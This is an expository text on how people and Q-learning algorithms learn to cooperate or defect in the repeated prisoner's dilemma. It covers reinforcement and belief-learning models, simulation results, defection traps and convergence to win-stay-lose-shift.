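Here α and β determine how people open a game they have never played, and e(s) is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each supergame, experience changes to

e(s+1) = e(s) + λ·a(s)·V(s),

where a(s) is 1 if the player opened with cooperation and −1 if the player opened with defection. V(s) is the player's total rescaled payoff from the supergame, and λ sets the strength of learning. The estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

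In the remaining rounds, a player cooperates with probability 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, and 1.2% after mutual defection. The 35.5% rate applies to both the player who defected and the player who cooperated, which is the defining feature of a semi-grim strategy. The economist Yves Breitmoser proposed this description of human play in 2015, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment that pairs people with an AI player, still relies on it.

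Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder illustrate the learning rule with a game in which g and l are both 2 and δ is 0.8, so a supergame lasts five rounds on average. In this game, ΔRD is zero, and a player with no experience cooperates in the first round 43.3% of the time.

| What happens in the first supergame | Player's total payoff | Chance of opening with cooperation next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate for five rounds | 5 | 65.6% |
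| Player exploits the partner once, then both defect | 3 | 30.6% |
| Partner exploits the player once, then both defect | −2 | about 35% |
| Both defect for five rounds | 0 | 43.3% |

When one player exploits the other, both become less likely to cooperate, because the defector gets a positive payoff for defecting and the cooperator gets a negative one for cooperating. Two players who always defect learn nothing, because the rescaled payoff for mutual defection is zero. With the raw points from the New York experiment, each would have earned 25 per round, and the same formula would have strongly reinforced defection. So IRL-SG still has the problem of choosing which payoff to treat as zero. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimated the zero point from the data, the predictions got very slightly worse, which suggests that the payoff for mutual defection is a reasonable choice for people.

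Because V is a total, players learn more from long supergames than from short ones, and they mostly learn to cooperate. In the example, one round of mutual cooperation raises the opening rate only to 48%, while twelve rounds raise it to 87%. A player who exploits the partner once and then meets only defection earns 3 whether the supergame lasts one round or twelve. People do respond to length in this way. From a survey of 15 papers, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that players are about six percentage points more likely to open a supergame with cooperation if their previous one lasted 15 rounds instead of five, even though the new partner is usually someone else. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, find that the length of early supergames substantially affects cooperation in later ones. When Fudenberg and Karreskog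 Rehbinder replaced the total payoff with the average payoff per round, the model fitted worse.

### Why only the first move learns

The data approximately support the idea that people learn how to open a supergame but learn nothing about how to continue it. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided their observations at a ΔRD of 0.133. People opened with cooperation 32% of the time below this threshold and 70% above it, but their reactions barely differed. They cooperated after mutual cooperation in 95% of cases below the threshold and 97% above it, and after mutual defection in 4% and 7%. The first-round outcome alone explains 58% of the variance in how much a person cooperates in the rest of the supergame. Adding g, l, δ and ΔRD raises that by less than one percentage point.

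The approximation is weakest in the second round. After both players defected in the first round, people cooperated 15% of the time in the more favorable games and 6% in the others.

The pattern may arise because later moves aren't worth much effort. In simulations against opponents who follow the fitted model, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that the best player with no learning earned 43.6 points per session. Adjusting the first move through learning raised this to 54.3, and also learning every reaction added only about one more point.

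Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, collected 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated game. They wrote one equation for the first move and another for later moves, which also used the previous round. They fitted the equations to 29 versions and predicted the thirtieth, repeating this for each version. The correlation between predicted and actual average cooperation was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for functional EWA. However, the EWA model scored single actions from round to round and could not use δ, so its low correlation is only weak evidence about how well EWA would work when applied to whole strategies. Nay and Vorobeychik's own model has no learning between supergames, so it cannot produce drift over a session.

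Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute that semi-grim play describes individuals. In their pooled data, five simple strategies, including AllD, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, perfectly account for 84% of play in supergames of more than one round, once people have some experience. A 35.5% chance of cooperating after a mismatch could therefore be an average over people who always cooperate after one and people who never do. This may not matter for predicting a session's average, but it matters somewhat for predicting one person's next move. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted 87.6% of moves correctly with a single IRL-SG type and 88.3% with three, while a machine-learning method reached about 91%.

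### Tests on sessions and games the model had not seen

The data come from 17 papers and cover 161 sessions, 2,612 people and 232,298 choices. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided the sessions into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the tenth, and rotated until they had a prediction for every session. For each prediction, they simulated a population that started with no experience and played supergames of the same lengths as the real ones. The simulation uses nothing about what the real participants did. Nobody knows the supergame lengths in advance, but the competing methods had information about them too.

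| Method | Squared error, held-out sessions | Squared error, unseen kinds of game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average every time | 0.0517 | 0.0885 |
| Regression on ΔRD alone | 0.0189 | 0.0255 |
| Best machine-learning method | 0.0143 | 0.0235 |
| IRL-SG | 0.0138 | 0.0177 |

An error of 0.0138 means that a typical prediction misses a session's cooperation rate by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 23 for predicting the average every time. IRL-SG's advantage over the regression is statistically significant, but its advantage over lasso, the best machine-learning method on this test, is far too small to be statistically significant. So on held-out sessions, IRL-SG, with six interpretable parameters, predicts about as well as flexible algorithms that use more features.

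The right-hand column shows the results of a harder test. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder sorted the games into five groups by how favorable they are to cooperation and predicted each group from the other four, so a method might have to predict play in games where cooperation can't be an equilibrium after training only on games where it can. Every method did worse on this test, but IRL-SG's error rose by less than the others'. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, were the best machine-learning method at predicting how cooperation changes over a session, but on unseen kinds of game their error was 0.0454, almost twice that of a straight-line fit on ΔRD. Support vector regression was the best machine-learning method on this test, and IRL-SG's lead over it narrowly missed statistical significance.

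Adding detail to the model hardly helped. Letting players learn every reaction gave an error of 0.0139 on held-out sessions, and discounting old experience gave 0.0143. Allowing two types of player with different parameters gave 0.0136, a tiny improvement for seven more parameters. With 161 sessions, the comparison could easily miss a modest difference, so these results don't prove that people are alike or that they never forget.

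### When cooperation falls, rises or depends on chance

In the experiments, first-round cooperation falls over a session when ΔRD is negative and rises when ΔRD exceeds about 0.15. Between 0 and 0.15, it stays near 50% on average. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette shows the same split without a learning model. Cooperation fell from 36% in the first supergame to 16% in the seventh where it was not risk-dominant, but rose from 54% in the first to 63% in the fifteenth where it was risk-dominant, though the sample had shrunk by then.

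The IRL-SG equations show why ΔRD should matter for learning. Suppose everyone opens with cooperation with probability x, and suppose that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both last once they begin, as they nearly do under the fitted reactions. Two cooperators each earn 1/(1−δ) on average and credit it to cooperating. Two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the cooperator gets −l in the first round and the defector gets 1 + g. From the second round on they have the same expected payoff, since they react to the mismatch in the same way. The cooperator credits that later payoff to cooperating and the defector credits it to defecting, so it cancels out of the group average. The average push toward cooperation is therefore proportional to

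x²/(1−δ) − x(1−x)(1+g+l).

This is positive when x is above a tipping point,

x* = u/(1+u), where u = (1−δ)(1+g+l).

When ΔRD is zero, u is 1 and the tipping point is one half. The tipping point is lower when ΔRD is positive and higher when it is negative. This gives a reason for the even odds in the definition of risk dominance, since they mark the level of cooperation at which this kind of learner is in balance. People with no experience open with cooperation only 43% of the time when ΔRD is zero, so ΔRD has to be somewhat above zero before a typical group starts above its tipping point.

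The table applies this to the six games in the 2011 experiment. The last two columns come from simulations in which Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder ran 1,000 groups of 14 players through 10,000 supergames of each game.

| R | δ | ΔRD | First opening move, model | First opening move, observed | Tipping point | Median cooperation after 10,000 supergames | Middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
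| 32 | 1/2 | −0.32 | 34% | 34% | 73% | 1% | 0–4% |
| 40 | 1/2 | −0.11 | 40% | 54% | 56% | 1% | 0–5% |
| 32 | 3/4 | −0.07 | 41% | 34% | 58% | 6% | 0–38% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 47% | 57% | 45% | 40% | 0–79% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.14 | 48% | 37% | 39% | 51% | 18–83% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.36 | 55% | 57% | 29% | 80% | 54–100% |

The tipping point is only a rough guide to real sessions. With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, the New York students began above it, at 57% cooperation, yet first-round cooperation averaged 39% over all supergames. With R = 40 and δ = 3/4, they began just below it, and cooperation rose. These are the two games with a ΔRD between 0 and 0.15, where the average push is weak and chance matters more.

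Cooperation rates depend partly on luck, both in which partners people meet and in how long the supergames last. At a ΔRD of 0.11, the middle 90% of simulated groups still ranged from 0% to 79% cooperation after 10,000 supergames. With 100 players per group, the range narrowed to between 15% and 64%, and with 1,000 players to between 24% and 60%. When every supergame also lasted its expected number of rounds, the range shrank to between 44% and 49%, so in large groups most of the remaining spread comes from supergame length. Real sessions vary similarly. For games with a ΔRD between 0 and 0.15, average cooperation ranged from 15% to 70% in the middle 90% of sessions, compared with 21% to 65% in simulations of the same length. An experimenter who runs only three sessions of such a game could easily report the wrong trend.

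A simulated group can stay at 40% cooperation for a long time, instead of moving to full cooperation or full defection, because players form habits. A player who nearly always defects keeps earning something from cooperators, which reinforces defection even if cooperating would have earned more. In the game with ΔRD = 0.11, a player who nearly always cooperates earns about 2 from each fellow cooperator and loses about 0.3 to each defector, which on balance reinforces cooperation as long as more than about 14% of the group cooperates. Both habits can therefore last in the same group. Habits also let the model explain why some people persistently defect in games that strongly favor cooperation, without assuming that they started with different preferences.

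According to the fitted model, by the last supergame experience accounts for about 88% of the differences in opening moves between treatments, and the direct effect of ΔRD accounts for the rest. ΔRD predicts cooperation mainly because it predicts what people will learn from experience. The model also implies that two games with the same ΔRD can produce different cooperation rates if one has a larger g and the other a larger l, but nobody has run enough matched experiments to test this.

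The figures for 10,000 supergames are extrapolations, since the median participant played 21. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested a shorter extrapolation by fitting the model to the first halves of some sessions and predicting the second halves of others. The model's error was 0.0220, compared with 0.0254 for the best machine-learning method and 0.0281 for the regression on ΔRD. This is decent evidence that the model can extrapolate to experiments twice as long, but much weaker evidence that it can extrapolate to ones several hundred times as long.

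### What a belief learner would do differently

Dal Bó and Fréchette had fitted a different learning model to their 2011 experiment. They estimated that AllD and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80% of play among experienced subjects, so their model lets players choose only between those two. Each player uses weighted fictitious play to estimate the probability b of meeting tit-for-tat, inferring a partner's strategy from the partner's opening move. The player then usually picks the strategy with the higher expected payoff, and makes fewer errors with experience.

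The two models make opposite predictions about a player who has just exploited a cooperator. In IRL-SG, the player becomes less likely to open with cooperation because defecting paid off. A belief learner becomes more likely to cooperate, because it has just met someone who seems to play tit-for-tat and so raises b. The predictions also differ after mutual defection, which makes a belief learner more pessimistic but leaves an IRL-SG player unchanged.

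Some of the evidence favors belief learning. In all six treatments, subjects were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. In the pooled survey data, which allow for trends over a session, the effect is 12 percentage points. IRL-SG predicts such an effect for people who had cooperated themselves and the reverse for people who had defected. The published regressions don't separate the two groups, so they can't settle the matter, though it's awkward for IRL-SG that the effect is positive even in the game where almost everyone learns to defect. (Cooperation was falling throughout those sessions, which could produce part of the correlation.)

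Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated their model separately for each subject and simulated 1,000 sessions of each treatment. The simulations got the direction of change right in all six treatments, and average cooperation was generally within about five percentage points of the data. But they drew the simulated players for each treatment from people who had played it, so this shows a good fit more than an ability to predict. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder adapted the model to predict held-out sessions, its error was 0.0191, no better than the regression on ΔRD. Replacing beliefs with reinforcement, while still having players choose among whole strategies, reduced the error to 0.0175. IRL-SG's error was 0.0138, a larger reduction, so much of its advantage probably comes from how it treats moves after the first, and less from reinforcement as such.

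Both models predict very little long-run cooperation in the games with a negative ΔRD and about 40% with R = 48 and δ = 1/2. They differ in the game that most favors cooperation, with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, where Dal Bó and Fréchette's simulations approach 100% cooperation and the median IRL-SG group reaches 80%. Under belief learning, a habitual defector among cooperators eventually learns that tit-for-tat would earn more, but under IRL-SG the same person never does.

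### Where the fitted model may not apply

All the sessions used for IRL-SG had two players who saw each other's moves perfectly and did not know which round would be the last. People seem to use strategies with longer memories when moves are sometimes not carried out as intended or are seen imperfectly. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say there are too few experiments under these conditions to tell whether ΔRD still matters. There is also little data for extending the model to larger groups, because most experiments on group size use games with a fixed number of rounds, as the economists Martinez Martinez and Normann point out. Even with two players, a model whose later reactions never change cannot produce the increasingly early defections that Embrey and colleagues found in games with a known last round.

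The fixed reactions are also the main obstacle to applying the estimates to other learners. In the game with g = l = 2 and δ = 0.8, the tipping point is about 51% with the full set of fitted reactions. If players continued mutual cooperation only 90% of the time instead of 99.5%, it would rise to about 60%, even though ΔRD would still be zero. An algorithm that experiments at random, or that has to learn every reaction from scratch, could therefore drift toward defection in a game where people's cooperation rate would hold steady. Consistent with this, Kasberger and colleagues find that Q-learning algorithms tend to cooperate less than people, particularly when cooperation is risky.

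## How Q-learning reaches defection or cooperation

A Q-learner has none of the fixed reactions that people have in IRL-SG. It learns every response from its own payoffs and has to try an action to find out what it earns. Watkins designed the algorithm for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change, where it finds the best policy given enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks over time. When two Q-learners play each other, each one's environment changes as the other learns, so that guarantee no longer holds. The pair may end up defecting, cooperating or cycling between the two, depending on the details.

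### The update, with and without memory

The simplest version keeps one value for each action, Q(C) and Q(D). After taking action a and earning payoff π, the learner changes that action's value to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η·[π + δ·max(Q(C), Q(D)) − Q(a)]

and leaves the other value alone. The bracket compares the old value with a new estimate, which is the payoff just earned plus the discounted value of the better action. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the value moves a tenth of the way toward the new estimate.

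A Q-value estimates the long-run total of payoffs, with future payoffs discounted by δ. Let δ be 0.8 in the running example, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Earning 3 in every round is then worth 3/(1−0.8), or 15, and earning 1 in every round is worth 5. The two learners usually play one unbroken game, so δ is only a weight on future payoffs, not the probability that a supergame continues.

This version cannot react to the partner's last move. A learner with one round of memory keeps separate values for each situation s, meaning the pair of moves in the previous round:

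Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η·[π + δ·max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)],

where s′ is the pair of moves the players have just made and b runs over the two actions available next. There are four situations and two actions, so the learner stores eight values. Ranking C against D in each situation gives 16 possible strategies, including AllD, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) counts 256 pairs of such strategies for two learners, and treats each learner as facing a fixed environment for as long as the other's strategy stays the same.

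The learner also needs a rule for exploring. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the higher value. With ε = 0.1, it takes the higher-valued action 95% of the time, however small the gap. Under the Boltzmann rule, the gap matters:

P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp((Q(D) − Q(C))/T)).

This is the logit rule from the human models, with the temperature T equal to 1/λ.

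### Where the match with EWA fails

To compare the memoryless version with EWA, hold EWA's experience count N at 1/η and set φ = ρ = 1 − η. The EWA formula then reduces to

A_j ← (1−η)·A_j + η·m_j·π_j,

where m_j is 1 for the action taken and w for the other action.

With w = 1, this corresponds to a Q-learner that updates the values of both actions every round, using what the untaken action would have earned. The Q-learner also adds η·δ·max(Q(C), Q(D)) to both values, but this term doesn't change the gap between them. Under the Boltzmann rule, the two models therefore choose with the same probabilities if they start with the same gap.

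With w = 0, Q-learning matches EWA less closely. Both models learn only from the payoff earned, but EWA shrinks the score of the untaken action every round and Q-learning leaves it unchanged, so a Q-learner can keep an outdated value of cooperation for thousands of rounds. The term for future payoffs causes a larger difference, because it now enters only the value of the action taken. A memoryless learner cannot represent how its own move affects what the partner does next, so this term gives it no useful information but still changes what it does.

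Each entry in the table is the change in Q(C) − Q(D) after one update with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, starting from Q(C) = Q(D).

| Own move, partner's move | Both values at 4 | Both values at 10 | Both values at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | +0.22 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| C, D | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| D, C | −0.42 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| D, D | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.22 |

If both players defect when a player's Q(C) and Q(D) are both 10, the new estimate for defection is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, so Q(D) falls to 9.9, below Q(C). Mutual defection therefore pushes a Q-learner toward defection only when the values are low, whereas in the action-by-action version of EWA it did so at every w.

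When both values equal Q, the bracket in the update becomes π − (1−δ)·Q, so the learner in effect has an aspiration level of (1−δ)·Q. This level is 0.8, 2 and 3.2 in the three columns. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) likewise describes Q-values as aspiration levels attached to single actions. In the Bush–Mosteller model, an aspiration level between 1 and 3 allowed satisfied cooperation, which corresponds to Q-values between 5 and 15.

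The zero point of the payoffs can also affect Q-learning, through the starting values. Adding a constant c to every payoff changes nothing if the programmer also raises every starting value by c/(1−δ). If the starting values stay at zero, a positive c makes them more pessimistic estimates of future payoffs, and play can change.

### Averaged models and temporary cooperation

Random updates are hard to analyse, so researchers often replace them with their average effect. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) examine two earlier models of this kind, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both models implicitly assume that the learner updates both values at every step, which is equivalent to setting w = 1. The future-payoff term then cancels, and the two learners settle at a single point within a few hundred steps. With T = 1, they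 settle at 22.7% cooperation, as did two belief learners with λ = 1 in this game. The cooperation rate approaches zero as T does.

Goll and colleagues then ran the actual algorithm, which updates only the value of the action taken, with η = 0.01, T = 1 and δ = 0.8. In one run, the learners began with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70%, soon approached full cooperation, and stayed there for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, and the learners oscillated without settling. If the run had been stopped after a million steps, cooperation would have looked stable.

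Cooperation lasts so long because the learner almost never tries defecting. Steady mutual cooperation raises Q(C) toward 15. If Q(D) is still near 1, the gap is about 14, and the Boltzmann rule selects defection about once in 1.2 million rounds. That defection earns 5 and gives a new estimate of 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but with η = 0.01 it raises Q(D) by only about 0.16. Each defection makes the next one slightly more likely, so cooperation declines very slowly at first and then faster.

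The later oscillations also come from unequal updating. Suppose one learner almost always defects. Its partner then cooperates about 27% of the time, since defecting against a defector earns only 1 more than cooperating. The defector underestimates the value of cooperating and corrects its estimate slowly because it seldom cooperates. As the estimate rises, the defector cooperates more, its partner quickly learns that defecting now has a high payoff, and they swap roles.

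Starting values and δ both affect the outcome. When Goll and colleagues set the starting values around 25, which is what earning 5 forever is worth, the long cooperative phases did not occur. With δ = 0, the learners eventually settled near 22.7% cooperation from any start. In the researchers' averaged model, which allows for unequal updating, this rate becomes unstable once δ passes about 0.75. A higher δ therefore replaces a steady low rate of cooperation with oscillation. For the New York students, a higher δ instead made it easier to learn to cooperate.

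### Linked estimates and cycles

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that two memoryless learners using the ε-greedy rule can cooperate most of the time, with short episodes of mutual defection in between. Each learner explores independently, but their estimated values become linked because each one's payoff depends on both moves.

For example, suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.8, and both learners start with Q(C) = 14 and Q(D) = 13.8, so both are cooperating.

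| What happens in the round | Learner 1: Q(C), Q(D) | Learner 2: Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.00, 13.80 | 14.00, 13.80 |
| Learner 1 tries defection, learner 2 cooperates | 14.00, 14.04 | 13.72, 13.80 |
| Both defect | 14.00, 13.86 | 13.72, 13.62 |
| Both cooperate | 14.02, 13.86 | 13.75, 13.62 |

When one learner tries defecting while the other cooperates, defection becomes the higher-valued action for both, because the defector gets a high reward and the cooperator gets nothing. Mutual defection then lowers Q(D) for both, while Q(C) keeps the high value it acquired during mutual cooperation. Both learners return to cooperation together, so neither learns how badly a cooperator does against a steady defector. The sequence looks like defection, punishment and reconciliation, although neither learner has any memory of past moves.

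Banchio and Mantegazza derive when such cycles can persist by letting the updates become very small and very frequent. They study a family of games in which g and l are equal. In rescaled payoffs, their condition on exploration becomes

ε < 1 − √(g/(1+g)).

With g = l = 0.125, the cycles persist up to ε = 0.67, far above the exploration rates that programmers normally use. This formula doesn't apply to the running example, where g = 1 and l = 0.5, but the same equations give a limit of about ε = 0.35. At ε = 0.1, they predict that cooperation has the higher value 94% of the time.

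The discount factor δ does not appear in this condition, although g/(1+g) is the equilibrium threshold for δ. The cycles can therefore occur even at δ = 0, where the learner puts no weight on the future and cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Neither ΔRD nor the equilibrium threshold can predict the cycles, because both depend on δ. Goll and colleagues saw no such cooperation at δ = 0, probably because of the choice rule. Near a tie, a Boltzmann learner tries both actions about equally often, which keeps both value estimates up to date, while an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 still tries the lower-valued action only 5% of the time.

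Banchio and Mantegazza checked the theory with simulations of 100,000 rounds, using η = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Mutual defection prevailed only when g was large, meaning that cooperating brought little benefit. They also varied the starting values in the game with g = l = 0.125. In every run that started where the theory predicts cooperation, the agents cooperated more than half the time. They cooperated that often in only some of the runs that started where it predicts defection.

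The derivation assumes that both learners start with identical values. Without that assumption, the equations become chaotic. But the simulated learners still go through similar cycles, even though they soon differ because they explore at different times.

### Updating one action or all of them

If the cycles depend on an outdated value of cooperation, keeping that value current should end them. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already seen this in simulations of two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Prices stayed above the competitive level when each seller updated its estimate of only the price it had charged, but fell to that level when each seller updated its estimates of every price, using the profit it would have earned against the rival's actual price.

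Banchio and Mantegazza explain the result with a version that has only two prices. Each seller earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.67 and l = 1.67. With one-price updating and no weight on the future, the sellers can settle on either price, depending on their starting values. With all-price updating, they reach the low price whatever their starting values.

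They also prove that in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is always better, a learner that updates all its actions equally fast ends up taking that action, whatever algorithm its partner uses. A learner that receives only the payoff of the action it took can equalize the speeds by dividing each update by the probability of that action, so that rare actions get larger updates.

This agrees with the action-by-action EWA calculation. People's w is typically about 0.5, between the values for the two kinds of Q-learner. Neither kind is a safe basis for predicting human play, and giving an algorithm more information may not make it more cooperative.

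### Defection traps

The cycles continue only while the Q-values are high. In the running example, once Q(D) has settled at 5 and Q(C) at 4, mutual defection no longer lowers either learner's Q(D). If one learner tries cooperating alone, it earns nothing and its Q(C) stays at 4. Its partner earns 5 for defecting, which raises the partner's Q(D) and makes a later return to cooperation harder.

Compte calls such a state a trap, and shows that two learners can escape only if both try cooperation at the same time. When they do, each learner's Q(C) moves toward 3 + 0.8 × 5, or 7. With η = 0.1, it would rise from 4 to 4.30, 4.57, 4.81 and 5.03, so the pair needs four such rounds to pass 5, with neither learner trying cooperation alone in between. At ε = 0.1, both try cooperation in the same round about once in 400 rounds, but each learner tries it alone about once in 21.

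Compte simulated a game in which a lone defector earned 2.5, two cooperators earned 2 each, two defectors earned 1 each and a lone cooperator lost 0.5. The learners started with a slightly higher value for defection than for cooperation and played 10,000 rounds. The second column of the table applies the calculation above to Compte's payoffs, and the other columns give the share of simulated pairs that escaped.

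| Learning rate η | Coincidences needed in a row | Escaped, ε = 0.025 | Escaped, ε = 0.1 | Escaped, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 92% | 100% |

Pairs that escaped a trap could fall back into one. With η = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, 92% of pairs escaped at some point, yet both learners cooperated in only about 16% of rounds. Fast learning and frequent exploration make a pair more likely to start cooperating, but also more likely to stop. Between the cooperative phases and the traps, Compte found disorganised phases in which the two values stayed close together and the learners kept switching actions. Some of these phases ended when both learners switched to cooperation at once. Others lasted so long that the values sank and the pair fell into a trap.

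Random shocks to payoffs made cooperation harder to sustain, as they do for people in the repeated game. Defection was especially hard to escape when the shocks hit each learner separately.

A small bias toward cooperation helps a Q-learner. Compte had a learner cooperate whenever Q(C) plus a fixed bonus exceeded Q(D). With a bonus of about 4% of the value of mutual defection, a learner facing an unbiased partner raised its average payoff from 1.16 to 1.45, and the pair cooperated in half of all rounds. Doubling the bonus cut mutual cooperation to 19% of rounds, and the unbiased partner earned 1.89 by exploiting the biased learner.

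Traps also affect whether Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles can last forever. Their analysis makes the updates very small while exploration stays fixed, so an unlucky run of experiments cannot knock the learners out of the cycle. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) instead studies the long run when exploration continues at a very low rate. It proves that the learners adapt to the strict Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of mutual defection, and attributes the collusion in simulations to insufficient learning. On this account, the cycles are a long but temporary phase.

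Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, also studies the limit in which experimentation dies out, but finds that learners may end in either cooperation or defection, depending on a formula that links the learning rate to the payoffs. The escape calculation suggests why the learning rate matters. In the running example, a learner with η above 1/3 needs only one coincidence to leave the trap, while a slower learner needs several. The two results rest on different assumptions about how learners explore, so neither establishes how long cooperation lasts for every memoryless Q-learner.

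### From AllD to win-stay-lose-shift

When agents remember the previous round, cooperation can be an equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that plays against a copy of itself, with both copies sharing one table of eight values. When exploration is rare, the only strategies that can be stable against themselves are always defect (AllD), grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift.

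Tit-for-tat isn't among them. In the running example, a player whose tit-for-tat partner has just exploited it can retaliate, which starts alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, or cooperate and earn 3 every round from then on. Cooperating is better when δ is above 2/3. When δ is below 2/3, defecting from mutual cooperation earns more than continuing it. A learner would therefore abandon tit-for-tat in either case.

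Win-stay-lose-shift is stable only if δ is greater than g. A player who defects against it gains g once, then loses 1 in the next round, when both players defect, before they return to cooperation. The condition is harder to satisfy than grim trigger's, which is δ ≥ g/(1+g). In the running example g is 1, so win-stay-lose-shift is never stable. Among the six games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, δ exceeds g in exactly the three with a positive ΔRD. In a game with a small g and a large l, δ could exceed g without ΔRD being positive, because l doesn't affect the stability of win-stay-lose-shift when exploration is rare.

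Exploration brings l back in. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, study a close relative of Q-learning that uses the average value of the next move, including exploratory moves, instead of the highest value. In the notation used here, their condition for win-stay-lose-shift is

δ > [2g + ε·(l − g)] / [2·(1−ε)²].

In the laboratory game with R = 40, an algorithm can sustain this strategy only if δ exceeds 0.68 when it explores 1% of the time (ε = 0.01), or 0.84 when it explores 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). The students learned to cooperate at δ = 3/4, which is too low for an algorithm that explores 10% of the time to sustain the strategy.

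Learners won't necessarily find the strategy just because it is stable, but Bertrand and colleagues prove that they can reach it from AllD through lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. The example below uses η = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and no exploration. DD and CC stand for mutual defection and mutual cooperation in the previous round. The starting values are Q(DD,D) = 8, Q(DD,C) = 7, Q(CC,D) = 12 and Q(CC,C) = 11, and defection also has the higher value after a round in which only one player cooperated.

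| Round | Previous round | Both players now | Value that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | Defect | Q(DD,D): 8.00 to 7.70 |
| 2 | DD | Defect | Q(DD,D): 7.70 to 7.43 |
| 3 | DD | Defect | Q(DD,D): 7.43 to 7.19 |
| 4 | DD | Defect | Q(DD,D): 7.19 to 6.97 |
| 5 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD,C): 7.00 to 9.80 |
| 6 | CC | Defect | Q(CC,D): 12.00 to 10.42 |
| 7 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD,C): 9.80 to 10.80 |
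| 8 | CC | Cooperate | Q(CC,C): 11.00 to 11.40 |

Mutual defection (DD) is worth only 5, so the value of defecting after DD falls, and in round 5 it drops below the value of cooperating. The players now use lose-shift, which makes them alternate between mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection. This lowers the value of defecting after CC, and after round 6 cooperating has the higher value there too. From then on they use win-stay-lose-shift and keep cooperating.

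The starting values must be optimistic, within specific limits. Q(DD,C) must be above 5, or the value of defecting will never fall below it and the players will defect forever. Q(CC,C) must be above 9.44, the long-run value of alternating after CC, or the players will remain in lose-shift. Q(CC,C) must also be below 15, or mutual cooperation would return less than the players expect. The proof also requires Q(DD,C) to start below 9.44 and Q(DD,D) to start below Q(CC,C).

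The payoffs of 5 and 0 never enter these updates, because two copies that don't explore always make the same move. The learner in the example therefore reaches win-stay-lose-shift even though the strategy isn't stable in this game. Once the learner explores, it can discover that defecting against a cooperator yields 5, so win-stay-lose-shift can last only if δ exceeds g. Reducing the payoff of 5 to 4 would be enough at δ = 0.8, since g would then be 0.5.

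Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore. If the learning rate η and exploration rate ε are small enough, a learner with the same kind of optimistic start reaches win-stay-lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/η. In simulations with g = l = 0.125 and δ = 0.6, they found frequent cooperation when both rates were small and none when the learner took the lower-valued action 20% of the time.

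They observed a similar route in a small neural network, whose starting values nobody can set directly. The network first trained against a partner that moved at random. Because such a partner cooperates half the time, a learner comes to expect high payoffs even though it also learns to defect. The network then trained against itself with steadily less exploration and reached win-stay-lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

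### Random fluctuations

The proof depends on the two players sharing one table, which keeps them closely coordinated. Barfuss and Meylahn gave each learner its own table and random starting values, so their results are better evidence of how often independent learners reach cooperation. They used two games, one with g = 0.5 and l = 0.2 and the other with g = l = 0.25, and set δ to 0.99.

Giving every update its average value removed the randomness from learning. At most 40–50% of starting points then led to win-stay-lose-shift, and only when η and ε were both below about 0.1. When the learners instead estimated those averages from batches of a few thousand rounds, the updates became noisy again and the share using win-stay-lose-shift rose above 80%. It came close to 100% for many combinations of settings, but stayed low when ε was 0.3.

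During these runs, the shares of pairs using AllD and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay-lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations push learners out of AllD and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay-lose-shift. The cooperation therefore looks lasting, though they do not prove it is permanent. Memory seems to change the effect of randomness, since chance events eventually push many learners without memory into a defection trap.

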